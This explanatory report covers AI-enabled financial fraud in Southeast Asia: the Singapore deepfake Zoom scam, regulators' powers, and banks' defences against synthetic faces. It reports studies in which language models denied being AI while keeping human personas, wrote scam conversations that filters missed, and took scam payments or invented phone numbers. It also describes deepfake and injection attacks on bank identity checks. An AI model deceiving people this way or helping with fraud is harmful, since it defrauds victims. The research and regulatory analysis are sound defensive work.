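# How Southeast Asian regulators are responding to AI-enabled financial fraud

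## What is AI-enabled financial fraud, and who regulates it in Southeast Asia?

AI-enabled financial fraud is the use of artificial intelligence to cheat people, companies or banks out of money. Fraudsters mostly use AI to impersonate someone. They use image and video generators to produce deepfakes, which are video, images or audio that AI has made or altered to make a real person appear to do or say something they did not. Voice-cloning software copies a person's voice from a recording and can then speak any text in it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent messages in the victim's own language and can keep many conversations going at once. Most of the schemes are old ones, such as fake investments, fake officials and fake invoices.

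Southeast Asia has many fraud victims and many perpetrators. Criminal groups, mainly in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, run scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers, some of them trafficked, carry out online fraud. Governments in the region have responded through central banks, police forces, telecom regulators and digital ministries. Each controls only part of the route that the messages and money take, and a fraud that came to light in Singapore in May 2026 passed through nearly all of it.

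### The meeting with the prime minister

According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), a man received a WhatsApp message with the profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, telling him to attend a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The scammers then emailed him from a Proton Mail address containing the secretary's name and title, requesting urgent funding and citing the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. They attached what looked like an official letter of guarantee, with the prime minister's signature and a promise that the government would repay the money within 15 business days. They also asked him to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and he did.

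The victim then joined a Zoom call, which the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes from a recording police later obtained. The people on screen appeared to include Prime Minister Wong, President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the minister Indranee Rajah, staff of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS, the central bank), Canada's foreign minister and an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates. Others seemed to represent the asset manager BlackRock and Dubai's financial centre. The scammers cast the victim as one of the private-sector participants. The supposed officials gave a briefing on the strait, and a deepfake of the prime minister closed the meeting with remarks that acknowledged the victim's attendance.

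Afterwards a scammer posing as a lawyer contacted him, and he sent at least S$4.9 million to a company's bank account in a series of transfers. He later became suspicious, contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May, and learned that he had been scammed. The median loss per scam case in Singapore in the first half of 2026 was S$1,350, so a loss this large was very unusual.

Little of the fraud needed AI. A competent forger could have produced the photo, the email address, the letter and the agreement twenty years ago. The deepfakes were not especially good, but they filled a meeting with important people who all treated the request as genuine. Police noticed that the speech did not match the speakers' lips, that all of it came through one account, and that the background was distorted and partly hid the Zoom logo. They concluded that the fraudsters had layered false speech over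 pre-recorded video. If so, the meeting was close to a recording with a personalised ending, and anyone who interrupted with a question might have got no answer. The police do not report whether the victim tried.

In March 2025, the Singapore Police Force, Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and Cyber Security Agency of Singapore had already warned companies about a nearly identical script in their *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation*: a WhatsApp message from a supposed executive, a Zoom call with fake bosses and sometimes fake MAS officials, a fake company lawyer, a non-disclosure agreement, and a transfer. On 6 May 2026, eight days before the S$4.9 million case became public, police issued the *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) about invitations to virtual meetings supposedly with the president and ministers.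 In the South China Morning Post article *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*, Beltran (2026) reported that criminals increasingly clone the faces and voices of leaders across the region.

### Where someone could have stepped in

The fraud started on WhatsApp, and a WhatsApp account needs a phone number. Telecom regulators decide how easily people can get one. In February 2026, Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), limited each subscriber to 10 postpaid SIM cards across all phone companies. Police deal with people who get round the rules, and on 9 May they charged three people with SIM card offences in connection with earlier cases that followed the same fake-official script. The Singapore Police Force's *Malaysian Man And Singaporean Woman To Be Charged* (2026) gives an example of a suspected SIM card offence, though it does not mention the fake-official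 cases. Police suspect the man of having used real customers' details to register extra SIM cards, which were later used in impersonation scams. He faces up to three years in prison, a fine of up to S$10,000 and up to 12 strokes of the cane.

The messaging service could also have made the approach harder. Singapore's police have power over such services under the Online Criminal Harms Act, a 2023 law against crime committed online. The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026) took effect on 17 August, three months after the fraud, and binds the providers that the government designates. One requirement, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Tightens Online Safety Measures* (2026), is that users must consent before an unknown contact can start a chat with them. Messaging services have until 31 January 2027 to comply.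 Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore tightens scam rules for social media, messaging and eCommerce platforms* (2026) lists WhatsApp among the services covered. The code also covers video calls, so one police office now oversees both the messaging service where this victim received his invitation and the kind of service where he met the fake prime minister.

No one has comparable authority over the AI tool. Police did not name the software in either May release, and even if they had, it is hard to say whom they could have ordered to act. Most makers of video generators are foreign companies, and anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained model's files) and run it on a private computer with no provider monitoring its use. Digital ministries come closest to having responsibility for these tools. In Singapore, IMDA publishes guidance on AI, but it is voluntary,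 and fraudsters will not follow it.

Banks are heavily regulated, but they have difficulty stopping fraud in which customers make the payments themselves, a problem that recurs throughout this subject. An unauthorised transaction is a payment that the account holder did not make, usually the work of someone with stolen passwords or card details. In authorised transfer fraud, the victim is deceived into sending the money. Singapore's police call these payments self-effected transfers, and the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) puts them at 80.8% of reported scams in the first half of the year, up from 78.8% a year before. Stronger passwords don't prevent these payments, because the bank's own customer is requesting them, on their own device, and wants them to go through. Loss-sharing rules, which make a bank, telecom firm or platform bear some or all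 of a victim's loss, determine whether the bank must repay any of the money.

Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, police can order banks to restrict a person's transfers, cash machine access and credit. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) explains that an officer must reasonably believe that the person is about to send money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect them. The order is a last resort, for when attempts to persuade the person have failed. It lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times, for a total of about six months. But police must first learn that someone is in danger, often from the family. The non-disclosure agreement therefore helps the fraudsters, since a victim who believes he has promised secrecy to his government is unlikely to tell his family.

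The S$4.9 million went into a corporate account. Fraudsters commonly move money through mule accounts, which are bank or wallet accounts that they often rent or buy from the owners. Banks check an applicant's identity before opening an account, and many now do this remotely by having the applicant photograph an identity document and then their own face. This is called e-KYC ("electronic know your customer"). Liveness detection tests whether that face, or a voice, comes from a live person rather than a recording or a synthetic image. Criminals can also use AI at this stage of a fraud, by opening an account with an invented face.

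Fraudsters don't need such a trick if a real person fronts the company. The Singapore Police Force's *Director And Company Secretary To Be Charged* (2026) describes two Singapore companies that received more than US$1 million in suspected scam money in 2023. Their foreign owners needed a local resident as director to satisfy Singapore's incorporation rules, and a corporate service provider found them one. The force's *42-Year-Old Man To Be Charged For Suspected Involvement In Money Laundering Activities* (2026) describes a man who set up a company as its sole shareholder and director and opened accounts for it at two banks. The accounts received S$32,778 and US$630,000. Neither case has a known connection with the Zoom fraud. At this stage, responsibility falls on the banks and their supervisor, the company registry, and the police, who prosecute the account holders under money-laundering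 law. Foreign police also have a role because money often leaves the country quickly. In October 2026, Singapore's police worked with the bank OCBC and the Cambodian National Police to recover US$12.8 million from a different fraud, according to the force's *USD 12.8 Million Recovered From Business Email Compromise Scam* (2026).

The last group is the people who wrote the script and hired everyone else. Neither May release reports an arrest for the S$4.9 million fraud itself. Only police and prosecutors can pursue these people, and the police say most of them work from abroad. Singapore therefore leads FRONTIER+, a police network that had grown to 14 jurisdictions by mid-2026. Investigators sometimes reach alleged members of the larger groups. The Singapore Police Force's *Singaporean Linked To Transnational Scam Syndicate Prince Holding Group Arrested And Charged* (2026) reports the arrest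 of a 44-year-old woman at Changi Airport on 5 November in a separate investigation.

### The bodies in seven countries

In July 2026, Singapore concentrated its police work on scams in a new Cyber Command, described in the Singapore Police Force's *SPF Forms New Cyber Command* (2026). The command now houses the country's anti-scam centre, a joint desk that takes reports, traces stolen money and gets banks to freeze it. The other six countries each divide the work in their own way, and the table lists their main bodies as of 2025.

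| Country | Central bank | Other financial authority | Police or anti-scam body | Digital or telecom regulator | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Monetary Authority of Singapore | None; MAS covers all of finance | Singapore Police Force (Cyber Command, Anti-Scam Centre) | IMDA; Cyber Security Agency | Personal Data Protection Commission |
| Malaysia | Bank Negara Malaysia | Securities Commission | Royal Malaysia Police; National Scam Response Centre | Communications and Multimedia Commission | Personal Data Protection Commissioner |
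| Indonesia | Bank Indonesia | Financial Services Authority (OJK) | National Police; Indonesia Anti-Scam Centre, under OJK | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Same ministry, until a separate agency exists |
| Thailand | Bank of Thailand | Securities and Exchange Commission; Anti-Money Laundering Office | Cyber Crime Investigation Bureau; Anti Online Scam Operation Centre | National Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission; digital economy ministry | Personal Data Protection Committee |
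| Philippines | Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas | Securities and Exchange Commission | Police Anti-Cybercrime Group; Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center | National Telecommunications Commission; information technology department | National Privacy Commission |
| Vietnam | State Bank of Vietnam | State Securities Commission | Ministry of Public Security | Ministry of Science and Technology | Ministry of Public Security |
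| Cambodia | National Bank of Cambodia | Non-Bank Financial Services Authority | National Police; Commission for Combating Online Scams | Telecommunication Regulator; posts and telecoms ministry | None |

Central banks can license banks and payment firms, write rules that bind them, inspect them and penalise them. They cannot arrest fraudsters, and they have no authority over phone companies or social networks. MAS has the widest remit of the seven because it also supervises insurers and the securities market. In Indonesia, Bank Indonesia oversees payment systems while OJK supervises banks, so rules about transfers and rules about opening accounts may come from different agencies. The securities commissions in the other countries license investment firms and can act against unlicensed ones, which matters because so much fraud involves fake investments.

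Police can investigate, make arrests and seize property. Singapore's police also have an unusual amount of direct power over private firms, since they can issue orders to banks and online services without going through another regulator. Anti-scam centres look similar across countries, but their legal powers usually come from the bodies that staff them. Malaysia's centre, for instance, brings together police, the central bank, the communications regulator, banks and phone companies, and each contributes the powers it already had.

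Telecom regulators and digital ministries license phone companies, set the rules for SIM card registration, and in most of these countries can get websites blocked. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency is more of a technical adviser; in 2026 it analysed two samples of Android malware for the police. Data protection authorities can investigate and penalise organisations that lose or misuse personal information. Fraudsters use this information to pick their targets, but the authorities have far more power over the company that leaked it than over the criminal who bought it. In Vietnam, the same ministry handles policing and data protection. In 2025, Cambodia had neither a general data protection law nor an authority to enforce one.

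### Why AI law plays so small a part

None of these bodies needs to know whether a fraud involved AI before it can act. Deceiving someone into handing over money is a crime whatever the means, and a bank must check the identity of anyone opening an account, whether an impostor uses a rubber mask or a synthetic image. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content* (2026), a written answer to a member of parliament, Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said police can order a service to restrict access to online content they reasonably suspect serves a scam, "regardless of whether it was generated through AI".

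A practical reason for drafting the law this way is speed. Shanmugam added that identifying AI-generated content usually takes a detailed forensic examination, which an investigation may not need and which may not settle the question. If a police power depended on proof that AI was involved, officers would have to get that proof before they could block a number or freeze an account, and by then the money would be gone.

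A general AI law, such as the one Vietnam passed in December 2025, mainly places duties on those who develop and deploy AI systems. The companies most likely to comply are those the state can already find. A criminal will not label a deepfake, and may be using software whose maker has no office or staff in the country. Banks, phone companies and large platforms have licences or customers to lose. The next steps planned by Singapore's home affairs ministry follow the same logic. By August 2026 it had proposed a Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill. The bill's listed aims, none of which mentions AI, are to let police and companies exchange information about scams, restrict services to identified persons, create offences for misusing online accounts, and strengthen the Online Criminal Harms Act and police operations.

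This approach leaves two gaps. First, the AI tool is the only link in the Zoom fraud for which no authority is clearly responsible. Requiring developers to refuse requests to imitate a head of government might at least make cruder attempts harder. The second gap is a lack of data. The member of parliament had asked how many reports of AI-generated impersonation the police had received in two years and how often they had acted on them, and Shanmugam replied that the police do not keep those figures.

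## How much of the fraud uses AI?

Nobody knows what share of financial fraud involves AI. Headlines about AI scams cite estimated losses from scams of every kind. There is better evidence on how the people who run online fraud use AI in their daily work, because researchers have interviewed some of them. There is also better evidence on whether language models could replace these people.

### What fraudsters use AI for

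*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews conducted between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders and 5 victims of romance-baiting. In this scam, someone builds a friendship or romance with the victim by text message over weeks, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Much of this work takes place in scam compounds. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

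The researchers added questions about AI only in late 2024, so their findings on it come from 34 interviews with insiders. All 34 said AI was part of daily operations and named ChatGPT. Workers used it to rewrite their drafts in a particular tone, translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and draft replies based on the conversation so far. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

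Synthetic faces and voices were also routine, which the researchers define as reported by at least three-quarters of the 34. When a victim who has texted an attractive stranger for weeks wants to see the person, the operation can arrange a short video call in which software replaces the worker's face. Fewer than 35% described attempts at automation, such as using a model to vary the opening messages or to let one worker answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

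The 34 people interviewed were not a random sample. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and several may have worked for the same group. A random sample of that size would almost never be unanimous if only half of these operations used ChatGPT, but unanimity in this sample is weaker evidence. The interviews also cover only romance-baiting, and a gang that runs fake shops or fake police calls may work quite differently.

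The *Asia and South Pacific Cyber Threat Assessment Report 2025/2026* from INTERPOL, the international police organisation, describes a wider range of uses. Member countries reported deepfake videos of celebrities, public figures and executives in fraudulent investment campaigns. The report also mentions AI-written phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), fake identities and cloned voices. It gives few cases, and its timeline of major AI-driven incidents in 2024 and 2025 has only four entries, one of which concerns pornography. The largest loss from a single incident is the US$25 million that an employee of a multinational company in Hong Kong transferred after a video call with deepfaked executives. Such cases show that AI-enabled fraud can cause large losses, but there are too few of them to show much about how common it is.

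### Could a language model replace the workers?

A romance-baiting operation has three stages. Workers contact many strangers, spend weeks gaining the trust of those who seem wealthy and receptive, and then hand them over to senior staff, who persuade them to pay. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by its personnel department. They found that 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. Because those conversations are scripted and conducted in text, a language model could in principle take them over. The other 13% ran the division, laundered money, maintained the technology and handled the final persuasion, which insiders considered too important to leave to software. The 87% is therefore the share of jobs in one division that a model might do, not the share of fraud that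 already uses AI.

To find out whether a model could manage the second stage, the researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, 22 of whom completed the study. For seven days, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each and believing that both were human. One partner was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025. The researchers had given it typing delays, small mistakes and summaries of earlier days' chats to make it more convincing. The other was a person the researchers had trained for six hours in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

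Participants trusted the model more than the human partners, based on a score that averages three standard questionnaires. If people trusted both equally, a gap at least this large would appear about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The advantage was clearest in emotional trust (p = 0.004), while the differences in reliability (p = 0.076) and trust in online settings (p = 0.085) were not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The model also got 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners, or about ten people against four in a group of 22.

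Those numbers have several limitations. The model recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, so some of the gap may come from the apps. The human partners were beginners who chatted as part of their ordinary jobs and, as the researchers acknowledge, had neither the months of practice nor the desperation of people in forced labour. The participants were volunteers told to keep talking, so the study did not test whether a model can hold a stranger's attention in the first few messages, when many targets drop out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending someone your savings.

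When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, which casts some doubt on the claim that the model passed for human. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, and some participants had asked the model whether it was an AI and believed its denial. Others may have suspected it during the conversation and carried on because nothing was at stake.

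Other features of the study may understate the danger. Most participants had university degrees, and the researchers think the participants were more digitally literate than typical targets. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones are much better. Still, the safest conclusion is that a language model could keep up a friendly conversation for a week and did at least as well as a briefly trained person.

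### Would commercial models refuse?

If fraudsters depend on ChatGPT, the companies that make such models might be able to stop them. To test safeguards, Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stay in a human persona, then asked each one whether it was an AI in five different ways, 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the model was an AI.

They also had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran these through content filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The filters detected none of the scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but for reasons other than fraud. In one case it classed a teasing compliment as harassment. Meta's filter caught 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. A romance-baiting conversation reads like two people getting to know each other,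 so a filter that examines one message at a time finds nothing to flag as a scam. The conversations were synthetic, though three experts on these scams checked 40% of them for realism.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested a much shorter scam, in which a seller on Facebook Marketplace offers free garden furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, told ten current models to play the seller, using ordinary instructions that never mentioned a scam. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer, from credulous to guarded, and also played the buyers in its own conversations. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

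Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused all 120 times, and Meta's Muse stopped to warn the buyer in 55 of its 120. When the model played the seller, the three less suspicious buyers paid 87% to 92% of the time. The guarded buyer, who wanted some sign of a real and traceable person, paid 21% of the time. Some sellers made up such a sign. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave the guarded buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations and was paid every time.

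Squire could read most of the models' private reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers. In 472 conversations the seller recognised the exchange as a possible scam, and in 133 of those it took the money anyway, sometimes after reasoning that it did intend to deliver the furniture. Counting only refusals gives a poor picture of which models were safe. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or gave a warning in only 7 of its 120 conversations, but in 88 others it agreed that the buyer should pay nothing until the furniture arrived.

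The 61% does not estimate how often people would pay, because models played both the buyers and the sellers. The buyers were instructed to want the furniture, given precise conditions for sending money, and told they were in a simulation. Squire warns against comparing the rates with human behaviour, and notes that when one model plays both roles, the results cannot distinguish a gullible buyer from a skilled seller. The sellers also may not have understood that they were agreeing to a scam. Their instructions do not state that the furniture does not exist, so a model could have believed it was an honest but pushy seller asking for the fee upfront, though that would not so easily excuse the invented phone numbers.

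The finding on cost probably applies best to real fraud. Running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents for each payment received, compared with a fee of US$35 or US$70. Insiders had told Gressel and colleagues that models cost more than trafficked labour, but that can hardly still be true for a scam this short. In half of the conversations that ended in payment, the buyer had paid by the third exchange. Romance-baiting takes weeks and far more text, so the saving there is less certain.

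### What the headline figures measure

In July 2026 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated losses from scams in 2025 at between US$88.3 billion and US$114.1 billion. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, an article from the investigative journalism network OCCRP, says the estimate covers only East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. Readers could easily mistake it for a global total in Fortune (2026), which reported it alongside a description of criminal groups whose reach extends far beyond Asia. The estimate therefore leaves out American victims, whose reported losses to scam operations based in Southeast Asia were US$10 billion in 2024, according to UN News (2026). It also provides little information about the seven countries whose regulators this report covers. The Singapore newspaper Tabla reported that the largest losses over the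 previous two years were in China, South Korea and Taiwan, and that most of the regional total came from investment fraud.

The estimate is three to five times the US$18 billion to US$37 billion that UNODC (2024) gave for 2023. Some of the increase comes from wider coverage, since the older figure included only East and Southeast Asia. The new range is also nearly US$26 billion wide, which suggests a good deal of guesswork, presumably about victims who never report. UNODC regards AI as a fundamental driver of the increase, according to JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026). That may be right, but the total cannot confirm it, because the total includes losses regardless of the tools fraudsters used and would also rise if they hired more workers or if more victims came forward.

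CNA's *Scam losses across Asia estimated at US$136.5b in past year* (2026) reported a higher estimate in November, from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which campaigns against scams. Its headline also included a warning about AI, but the figure covers all scams. "Asia" presumably includes India and other countries outside UNODC's area, and excludes Australia and New Zealand, so the two estimates neither confirm nor contradict each other. Totals like these can start from police reports, which miss unreported scams, or from surveys, which capture some of them. But when researchers scale up a survey to a whole population, a few respondents with very large losses can add billions to the total.

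INTERPOL estimates that financial fraud caused US$442 billion in losses worldwide in 2025, and it found that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, the business news site Zawya reported. This ratio does not show what share of the losses involved AI. It also may not measure how much AI raises profits, because the richest and best-organised gangs are probably the first to buy AI tools and would earn more than the others even without them.

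People can repeat totals for all fraud as if they were totals for AI fraud. For example, the timeline in INTERPOL's regional report describes criminals in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos using deepfakes in romance-baiting scams to "fuel" US$37 billion in losses. That number is the top of UNODC's range for 2023 losses from all scams against victims in East and Southeast Asia, most of which may not have involved deepfakes.

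Security companies' figures need the same care. Under a heading about AI-powered attacks, INTERPOL cites data from the security company Trend Micro on 6.5 billion cyber threats stopped across the region in 2024. These include malicious emails, files and websites of all kinds, and the data do not separate out those made with AI. The same report gives a 600% rise in deepfakes between February and June 2024, but this figure measures discussion of deepfakes on criminal forums and Telegram channels. Such discussion is a sign of interest, and some of it may have come from sellers. Percentage increases can also be large because the starting count is small. A company that detects 2 deepfakes one year and 32 the next can truthfully report a 1,500% increase.

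### Why the police have no count

For a regional report announced on 17 June, INTERPOL (2026) surveyed police forces in Asia and the South Pacific about cybercrime between January 2024 and March 2025. Eighteen countries replied. Claims Journal's *Asia Reports Sharp Rise in Cybercrimes and Scams, Interpol Says* (2026) noted that INTERPOL did not list them, so it is unclear how many were in Southeast Asia.

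More than half of the countries said that cybercrime made up over 30% of recorded crime, which INTERPOL's press release presented as a figure for the whole region. A third reported more than 10,000 online scams, and half reported losses above US$10,000, a sum that a single victim can lose. Asked to rank cybercrimes by the number of reported cases, the countries put "misinformation, manipulation, and deepfake-related crimes" fourth, behind online scams, data-stealing malware and ransomware. That category mixes political falsehoods and sexual images with fraud, and a scam that uses a deepfake of an executive to order a transfer might instead be counted as business email compromise, which came fifth. INTERPOL reports that two-thirds of the responding agencies use AI themselves, but it gives no figure for the share of scams that used AI.

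Police forces usually sort scams by pretext and channel, such as a fake official on WhatsApp. Victims can report both, and police can then warn the public about the pretext and press the company that runs the channel. Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, used similarly sorted South Korean police data to train software that sorts crime descriptions into 111 offences and scam text messages into seven tactics, and neither label depends on what software wrote the message.

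Victims usually cannot say whether a fraud used AI. A message translated by ChatGPT looks like any other, and translation was one of the routine uses that Gressel and colleagues found. A face-swapped call may have visible flaws, but investigators often have no reason to prove that the face was fake.

The law affects what gets counted. South Korea could count more than 800 reported cases of pornographic deepfakes in 2024 because making them is a separate offence, and police must establish that an image is fake to have a case. Singapore's police can act against a scam without proving that it involved a deepfake, so they have less reason to record the use of AI.

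Singapore's police do not record how much fraud uses AI. INTERPOL's report suggests that the other six countries keep informal tallies at most. Member countries told INTERPOL that AI incidents were growing rapidly, but the report gives no national counts. Police could easily add a question to the report form asking whether the victim saw or heard someone they now believe was fake. The answers would identify some deepfakes and cloned voices, but almost no use of AI to translate or draft messages. AI companies' account records and computers seized from scam compounds would reveal more about those uses.

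## What must banks do about synthetic faces and voices?

A criminal may use an AI-made face to open an account in another person's name or get into an existing one, or use a cloned voice or fake video call to persuade a bank employee or customer to send money. Banks can do a good deal about false identities, because they design the identity check and can refuse anyone who fails it. They have much less control over what a customer sees on a video call.

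### How a remote identity check works

When a customer applies through a bank's app, software first reads the photographed identity document and looks for signs of tampering. Face-matching software then converts the customer's selfie and the document photo into lists of numbers, measures how similar they are, and accepts the customer if the similarity passes a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers.

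A photo of the right person would pass a face match, so the bank adds a liveness test. Some tests analyse texture, depth and small movements, while others require the customer to blink or turn their head. Many apps also check the phone for a modified operating system or software that imitates a phone, and check whether anyone has already used the device to apply under other names.

Fraudsters can use synthetic media to fake an identity document, by altering its photo or generating the whole thing, or to fake a face. To fake a face, they can hold a picture or screen up to the camera, or bypass the camera and feed a prepared video straight into the app, which is called an injection attack. Entrust, which sells identity checks, warns that liveness tests alone cannot cope with modern attacks, because criminals can learn predictable prompts and a convincing deepfake can pass a test that only looks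 at the picture. Entrust profits from this advice, but the logic is sound, because a liveness test assesses the images it receives and a separate check has to establish that they came from the phone's camera.

### How criminals got past the checks

In late August 2024 an Indonesian lender reported that fraudsters were applying for loans with AI-altered photos. The lender already used face recognition, a liveness test and software to protect its app from tampering. Group-IB, the security company that investigated, found that the fraudsters had obtained other people's identity documents and changed details of the photos, such as clothing and hairstyle. They then presented deepfakes to the app as live images.

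Group-IB counted more than 1,100 attempts from 45 devices, or about 24 per device. The fraudsters may have used even fewer physical phones, because they probably ran software that makes one phone look like several. Checking one applicant's face at a time would miss this pattern, which is visible only when someone compares the devices used across many applications.

Group-IB also estimated that such fraud could cost Indonesia US$138.5 million over three months, but this figure deserves little weight. The company applied the lender's fraud rate of 0.05% to 166.2 million adults and assumed an average fraudulent loan of US$5,000. This gives US$415.5 million, three times the published total, and Group-IB does not explain the difference. The calculation also assumes that every adult in the country is a customer of an online lender with the same fraud rate.

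In the other incident, someone in Vietnam lost more than US$40,000 after completing a face scan in a malicious app, Vietnamese media reported in February 2024. Group-IB thought the app was probably GoldPickaxe but had no direct evidence. Group-IB's *Gold Rush is back to APAC* describes GoldPickaxe as a malicious app disguised as Thai government services, including a pension app. It asked victims to record their faces and photograph their identity cards, and it intercepted their text messages. Criminals could then use this material and a face-swapping service to make a deepfake of the victim.

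Group-IB had also not seen a documented case of criminals using the stolen recordings to enter a bank account. Thai police told the company that it was happening, and that criminals did it by installing the banks' apps on their own Android phones. Levin, who works for the deepfake-detection vendor Reality Defender, writes in *Three Deepfake Threats Financial Institutions Can't Ignore from Singapore's MAS* that deepfakes made from stolen recordings defeated face checks at multiple banks in Vietnam and Thailand. The police account is good reason to believe that the method worked, but it does not establish how often.

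These cases call for different defences. The Indonesian fraudsters had tampered with the lender's comparison photo, so a check against a government record might have stopped them. In Thailand, the deepfake showed the real account holder and would have matched a government record, so the bank had to rely on its liveness test and on noticing that the customer had suddenly changed phones.

### Singapore's advice on deepfakes

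The fullest official advice in the region is *Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes*, which MAS published on 18 September 2025. It groups the dangers into bypassed biometric checks, impersonation and false information, and lists controls for each. The law firm Linklaters summarises them.

To keep fraudsters from defeating biometric checks, MAS recommends that banks check documents for tampering, use liveness tests that work against deepfakes, and protect customers' devices against injection attacks. It also recommends that banks regularly test their systems with simulated deepfake attacks. To protect stored face data, it recommends encryption and "cancellable biometrics", in which the bank stores a transformed version of the data that it can revoke and replace after a leak, like a card number.

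The advice on impersonation mainly concerns the bank's own staff. MAS recommends training, tools on work phones and laptops that flag manipulated media during a call, and ways to verify who sent a message. High-risk payments should need extra verification and involve more than one person. Crowe's *Deepfakes and the Changing Risk Landscape for Finance Institutions* (2025) adds that staff should confirm requests through a separate, trusted channel. This is probably the most useful measure, since it works even when nobody notices that the face is fake.

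These controls do less to protect a bank's customers. Levin recounts a case from March 2025 in which a company's finance director in Singapore sent more than $499,000 after a Zoom call with a fake chief executive and fake colleagues. He became suspicious only when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, and authorities in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the first payment. The director worked for a customer of the bank, so training the bank's staff would not have reached him. For customers, MAS mostly recommends awareness campaigns. The March 2025 advisory from MAS and the Singapore Police Force told the public that MAS never asks anyone to transfer money, which is useful because people can apply it without judging whether a video is real.

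One example of false information is a fabricated video of a bank's chief executive announcing losses. MAS recommends that banks monitor social media, websites and news sources for fakes that misuse their name, add deepfake scenarios to their incident plans, and share information with other firms. Levin illustrates the danger with a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which caused American stocks to dip briefly in May 2023.

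The measures in MAS's information paper on deepfakes are not binding. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* (2025), the paper aims to raise awareness and describes measures that institutions "could implement". Singapore's Ministry of Law passed it on to dealers in precious stones and metals, who must also check their customers, but the ministry's *Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* only encourages them to review it and adopt the measures that apply to them. Banks' binding duty comes from MAS's older, more general anti-money-laundering notices, which require them to verify their customers' identities, including those of customers they never meet. A bank that kept accepting obvious deepfakes would risk breaking that rule.

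Linklaters considers the paper's standards extremely high and notes that MAS does not specify how firms can apply them in proportion to their business. A fund manager that has met all 20 of its clients has little use for protection against injection attacks, while a bank without branches may need every control on the list. Leaving that judgement to each firm lets banks change their defences as the fakes improve, but a bank cannot be sure it has done enough, and a customer harmed by weak controls has no specific rule to cite.

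The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, reached similar conclusions a month later. At their October meeting, its members agreed a paper on AI and deepfakes, *Horizon Scan* (FATF, 2025). The paper creates no new duties. It relies on existing standards, under which countries must make banks identify customers from reliable and independent sources and assess the risks of new technologies. It also warns that no consistent or enforceable global standard on AI exists, and that countries with less regulatory capacity are less likely to write their own rules.

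FATF describes criminals in one unnamed jurisdiction who merged details of victims and suspects into "hybrid" identities and used them to open accounts. The police there responded with stronger liveness checks, some built into hardware. FATF also lists warning signs that do not depend on recognising a fake face, such as several customers using the same device, an internet address that does not fit the customer's profile, and money leaving a new account as soon as it arrives. These signs may remain useful for longer than detection tools, which go out of date quickly.

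### Rules for a bank's own AI

Regulators also want banks to control the AI they use themselves, for example to approve loans, answer customers or flag suspicious payments. This is separate from defending against criminals' AI, though the two demands often appear together. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on cyber risks associated with generative AI* (2024), a July 2024 MAS paper covered deepfakes and AI-written phishing as well as leaks from the AI systems that banks deploy.

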